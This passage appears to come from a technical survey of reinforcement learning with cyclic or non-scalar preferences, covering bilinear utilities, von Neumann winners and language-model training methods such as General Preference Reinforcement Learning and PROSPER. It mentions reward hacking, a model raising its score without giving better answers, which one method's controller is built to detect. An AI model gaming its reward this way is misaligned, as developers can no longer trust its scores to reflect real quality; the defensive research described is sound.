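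The developers used the same cancer simulation, with 10,000 training runs for each learning method and 300 test patients. No other method did better than the racing method on both toxicity and tumour size, and this remained true when they added the death rate as a third measure. In a version with fewer deaths, the racing method and preference-based policy iteration received no more reward than constant or random doses, but more of their patients survived than under any other method. The developers suggested that the reward could not express the real objective. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that this particular reward did not express it, since a penalty larger than 60 for a death might have changed the outcome.

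A computer made all the comparisons in both cancer tests. Estimating the win probability from 100 runs of each of two policies uses 10,000 comparisons, far more than a person could make.

### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, use a theory by Peter Fishburn that replaces the utility of a trajectory with a number for each pair of trajectories. The number $\varphi(\omega,\omega')$ measures how strongly the designer prefers $\omega$ to $\omega'$. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that $\varphi(\omega,\omega')=-\varphi(\omega',\omega)$. To compare two distributions, we average over both:

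$$\varphi(A,B)=\sum_{\omega,\omega'}A(\omega)\,B(\omega')\,\varphi(\omega,\omega'),\qquad A\succeq B\iff\varphi(A,B)\ge0.$$

If $\varphi(\omega,\omega')=u(\omega)-u(\omega')$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ is 1 when $\omega$ is better than $\omega'$, −1 when it is worse and 0 for a tie, then $\varphi(A,B)=2W(A,B)-1$, which gives the win-probability rule.

We can also see how independence fails. If we mix $A$ and $B$ with the same $C$, the comparison becomes

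$$\begin{aligned}&\varphi\big(pA+(1-p)C,\;pB+(1-p)C\big)\\&\quad=p^2\varphi(A,B)+p(1-p)\big[\varphi(A,C)+\varphi(C,B)\big].\end{aligned}$$

With expected utility, the bracket equals $\varphi(A,B)$, so the whole expression is $p\,\varphi(A,B)$ and mixing preserves the preference. In the nine-trajectory cycle, the bracket is negative and outweighs $\varphi(A,B)$ in an equal mixture, so mixing with $C$ reversed the preference.

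### The von Neumann winner

When preferences form a cycle, every policy in it loses to some other policy, but a random mixture of policies can avoid losing to any of them. A von Neumann winner is a mixture $M$ with $\varphi(M,\pi)\ge0$ for every policy $\pi$. Under the win-probability rule, this means no policy beats the mixture more than half the time.

We can show that one exists using a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a policy and the first player's payoff is $\varphi$. If there are finitely many deterministic policies, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a mixture of them that guarantees the value of the game. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0.

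For the nine-trajectory example, let $M=xA+yB+zC$. Each policy beats the next one in the cycle by $\varphi=1/9$, so

$$\varphi(M,A)=\tfrac{z-y}{9},\qquad\varphi(M,B)=\tfrac{x-z}{9},\qquad\varphi(M,C)=\tfrac{y-x}{9}.$$

None of these can be negative, so $z\ge y$, $x\ge z$ and $y\ge x$. The three weights must therefore be equal, so the von Neumann winner chooses each policy one-third of the time and wins half its comparisons with each.

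The weights differ if the cycle is uneven. Gilbert and colleagues use three dice:

| Die | Possible rolls | Beats | Margin $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 4 with probability 5/6, otherwise 1 | $B$ | 14/36 |
| $B$ | 3 with probability 5/6, otherwise 6 | $C$ | 6/36 |
| $C$ | 2 or 5 with equal probability | $A$ | 6/36 |

In a three-way cycle, the weight of each option is proportional to the margin between the other two. The weights of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are therefore in the ratio 6 : 6 : 14, which gives probabilities of 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13.

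A von Neumann winner is at least as good as every other policy from the start of a run, even though the preference relation has cycles. But it may not be optimal in the stricter sense of Colaço Carr and colleagues. In a two-step version of the dice game, the agent first decides whether to throw $A$ and, if not, chooses between $B$ and $C$. After rejecting $A$, the von Neumann winner throws $B$ with probability 3/10 and $C$ with probability 7/10. From that history, always throwing $B$ is better, because $B$ beats $C$. So no policy is optimal both from the start and after rejecting $A$.

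### Learning the mixture

If the opponent's distribution $q$ is fixed, the best reply maximises the average of $\varphi(\omega,q)$. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward at the end of each run. Gilbert and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that plays against its own past:

- It records how often each final outcome has occurred so far and treats those frequencies as the opponent.
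- When a run ends, the agent's reward is the average of $\varphi$ between its outcome and the recorded ones.
- It updates its estimates of each action's value with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience without a model of the environment.
- The action values change quickly and the recorded frequencies slowly, so the agent has time to find a good reply before the opponent changes much.

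The algorithm therefore uses a reward without assuming that a fixed reward expresses the goal. Gilbert and colleagues prove that the recorded frequencies converge to those of a von Neumann winner. Random exploration makes the actual frequencies slightly worse, by an amount the designer can limit.

The current policy may not converge. In the dice experiment, the agent kept switching between the three dice, while the overall frequencies of its choices spiralled towards 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13 (shifted slightly by exploration). At any moment, a rival who knew which die the agent favoured could beat it. A designer who wants the mixture has to reproduce the long-run frequencies, for example by drawing at random from the agent's past policies.

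The experiments also included a quiz game, a small grid whose three final states form a preference cycle, and a car race in which driving faster raises the chance of leaving the track. In the race, finishing is preferred to elimination, and a faster finish is preferred to a slower one. Gilbert and colleagues compared their agent with ordinary Q-learning agents that lost one point per unit of time and 10, 25 or 40 points for an elimination.

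| Agent | Eliminated | Average finishing time | Bilinear agent wins | Bilinear agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear utility | 41% | 5.29 | – | – |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 34% |

The bilinear agent performed about as well as the agent whose penalty was 10, so a suitable ordinary reward can work about as well here. The bilinear agent needed no tuning, whereas finding the right penalty takes some trial and error, and that penalty would change with the track.

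The algorithm handles many-step tasks, but Gilbert and colleagues define $\varphi$ only on final states. A designer who cares about earlier events must record them in the state, which makes the problem larger. The designer also has to supply $\varphi$ for every pair of outcomes, since the algorithm does not learn it from people.

### Language models with cyclic preferences

Language models have too many possible responses to list $\varphi$ for every pair of responses. The General Preference Model, which Umer and colleagues build on, learns $\varphi$ instead. It turns each response into a vector made of $k$ pairs of coordinates. If one coordinate pair is $(a,b)$ for response $y$ and $(a',b')$ for response $y'$, that pair's score for $y$ against $y'$ is $ba'-ab'$. The model converts a weighted sum of the $k$ scores into a preference probability with the same S-shaped curve as Bradley-Terry.

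With one pair and vectors of length 1, each response is a point on a circle, and the score for two responses is the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120° apart form a cycle. With a weight of 1, each scores about 0.87 against the next and beats it about 70% of the time.

Umer and colleagues use this model to train a language model by trial and error. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses. Each response's score in each of three dimensions is its average score against the other seven. The method rescales these averages so that all three dimensions have the same spread within the group, then adds them with weights that depend on the prompt. Training makes responses with high totals more likely and penalizes the language model for moving too far from the original.

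A separate controller monitors for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. If one dimension starts to account for an unusually large share of the variation between responses, the controller reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away.

All the methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favor long answers. In the table, "cyclic" means the General Preference Model, and "scalar" means a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size.

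| Training method | Preference model | Length-controlled wins (%) | Raw wins (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | None | 40.30 | 37.90 | 1,837 |
| SimPO | None | 44.70 | 40.50 | 1,825 |
| SPPO | Scalar | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| SPPO | Cyclic | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |
| GPO | Scalar | 40.37 | 38.56 | 1,969 |
| GPO | Cyclic | 38.98 | 41.54 | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Scalar | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1,893 |
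| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | Cyclic | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |

(SimPO is a variant of direct preference optimisation without the reference policy. SPPO and GPO train in rounds on comparisons between the model's own responses. GRPO generates new responses at every step, as the new method does, but gives each one a single reward.)

The new method leads the best rival by almost 12 points in length-controlled win rate. Its lead in raw win rate is smaller, and GPO with a smaller cyclic model achieved practically the same raw rate, 48.25%. The advantage therefore comes largely from matching that rate with much shorter answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the new method won 1.3% of comparisons and the best rival 1.0%, a difference of one or two prompts. The new method also scored highest on MT-Bench (8.33 against 8.12) and WildBench (37.98 against 37.05).

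It is less clear that representing cycles caused the improvement. When SPPO and GPO switched from the scalar model to the cyclic one, their length-controlled rates fell. When Umer and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, the rate rose from 44.21% with one to 56.51% with three. One dimension can already represent a cycle, as the three points on a circle show, so this gain does not measure the value of representing cycles, although they treat the one-dimensional version as a scalar reward. Rescaling the dimensions separately added about 4 points. The controller added 3.67 points after three passes through the training data and 8.65 after five.

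The comparison did not include a set of ordinary rewards, one for each quality and rescaled in the same way, which might have worked as well. Umer and colleagues prove that their method rejects a policy that gains on one dimension if its weighted losses on the others are larger, but a weighted sum of ordinary rewards has the same property. When they contrast their method with scalar rewards, they assume a reward that already favours the bad policy.

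The method also reduces each response to one number before it updates the language model. In a group of three responses in an even cycle, each has an average score of zero, so training favours none of them. This result is sensible, but Umer and colleagues don't prove that the method finds a von Neumann winner.

### Several criteria at once

A response can do well on one criterion, such as accuracy, and badly on another, such as politeness, and preferences within each criterion may be cyclic. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of a Blackwell winner, a policy that maximizes its lowest win probability across all criteria and all rival policies.

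With one criterion, a policy can always guarantee a win probability of at least 1/2, but with several this may not be possible. Suppose one criterion always favours $y$, another always favours $y'$, and the policy gives $y$ with probability $x$. A rival that always gives $y$ limits the policy's win probability to $x/2$ on the first criterion, and a rival that always gives $y'$ limits it to $(1-x)/2$ on the second. The best choice is $x=\tfrac12$, which guarantees only 1/4 on each criterion. If the rival had to choose first, the policy could copy it and get 1/2 on both. Because the order of play matters, the minimax argument for a von Neumann winner no longer works.

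Zhang and colleagues also limit how far the rival may move from a reference policy. On a single criterion, a policy $\pi$ then has the value

$$V(\pi)=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{-\Pr(\pi\text{ beats }y')/\beta}\Big].$$

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and $\pi$ beats one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. For large $\beta$, the value is close to the average, 0.6. With $\beta=0.1$ it is about 0.37, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the worst case, 0.3. For each prompt, the training algorithm, PROSPER, finds the criterion on which the current policy has the lowest value and improves the policy on that criterion. PROSPER does not need to train a second language model as an opponent, because the formula already accounts for the rival's best choice.

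The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, another language model as the judge, and a separate checklist of criteria for each prompt. On Arena-Hard, with a third model judging, the original policy scored 42.4. A method that combined the checklist scores into one reward reached 42.5, and PROSPER reached 49.2. A simpler version of PROSPER that always compared the policy with the fixed reference reached 47.6.

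The simpler version still searches for the worst criterion, but its opponent is fixed. Each response therefore has a single win probability on each criterion, which works like an ordinary utility, so cycles cannot arise. This version achieved about three-quarters of PROSPER's improvement on Arena-Hard and two-thirds on length-controlled AlpacaEval, so most of the improvement did not require an opponent that adapts to the policy.

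The methods that do not assume a fixed reward still rely on numbers of some kind, and the two for language models learn from single responses rather than whole conversations:

| Method | Numbers required | Kind of task tested |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based policy iteration | Win counts from simulated runs | Many steps |
| Racing towards the Smith set | Estimated win probabilities between policies | Many steps |
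| Bilinear Q-learning | A strength of preference for each pair of outcomes | Many steps |
| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | Learned preference scores in several dimensions | Single responses |
| PROSPER | Preference probabilities for each criterion | Single responses |

### Whether people's preferences form cycles

Gilbert and colleagues write that intransitive choices are widely observed, citing a 1991 review by Fishburn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim and cites, among other work, a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Neither of these papers, nor the one by Umer and colleagues, measures how often cycles occur in the human comparisons that developers use to train agents.

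Zhang and colleagues measured cycles in the answers of a language-model judge. They gave it several responses to each of 100 prompts and asked it to compare every pair. Cycles were frequent when each prompt had enough responses. They were less common, but still occurred, when the judge considered one checklist item at a time instead of the whole list. This fits an explanation that Zhang and colleagues take from psychology, that cycles often arise when someone combines several objectives into a single judgement.

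Counting cycles can exaggerate how cyclic the underlying preferences are. A judge who tossed a coin for each of the ten pairs among five responses would produce at least one cycle 88% of the time, despite having no preferences. Zhang and colleagues averaged five answers per comparison and presented the responses in both orders, which reduces this noise but may not remove it when responses are nearly equal in quality. Stronger evidence would come from asking about the same three pairs many times and finding that each option in the cycle reliably beats the next.

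Pooled data can also contain a cycle when no individual's preferences are cyclic, as with the three customers who shared a robot. A method that handles cycles may still be useful in such cases.

### What a scalar reward leaves out

Huang and colleagues split preferences into a scalar part and a cyclic part. Let $s(y,y')$ be the log odds that $y$ beats $y'$. They write

$$s(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')+c(y,y'),$$

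where $r$ is an ordinary reward and $c$ averages to zero for each response. For a finite set of equally weighted responses, $r(y)$ is the average of $s(y,y')$ over the whole set, including $y$ itself.

Suppose that the first of three responses beats the second with log odds of 1 (a probability of about 73%), the second beats the third with 0.4 (60%), and the third beats the first with 0.1 (52%). The scalar parts of the three responses are then 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Subtracting the differences between them leaves a cycle in which each response beats the next with log odds of 0.5. There would be no cyclic part if the odds of the first beating the third equaled the odds of the first beating the second times the odds of the second beating the third, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

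A policy based only on the scalar part would always give the first response. The von Neumann winner gives it 28% of the time, the second response 7% and the third 65%. Despite this difference, the mixture improves the guaranteed win rate by only about 2.5 percentage points, because the first response loses to its strongest rival only 52% of the time. The scalar policy is also deterministic, and standard algorithms can find it.

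The approximation is much worse if the cycle is strong. In rock-paper-scissors, the scalar part is zero for all three moves, so maximizing it allows a policy that always plays rock, which always loses to paper.

A model with only a cyclic part has a different weakness, which is that it cannot represent a response that beats every member of certain cycles. In the General Preference Model with one pair of coordinates, a response beats only those within the half-circle on one side of it. Three responses spaced 120° apart never fit within one half-circle, so no fourth response can beat all three. More coordinates help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycle has no response that beats all its members. Adding a scalar reward solves this, because the best response can have a reward large enough to beat them all.

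Their combined model predicted preferences on the RewardBench 2 benchmark more accurately than either part alone, with a reported improvement of 1.23% for a two-billion-parameter model. Their method for training the language model relies mainly on the scalar part at first and brings in the cyclic part later, so that the language model learns broad differences in quality before finer ones.
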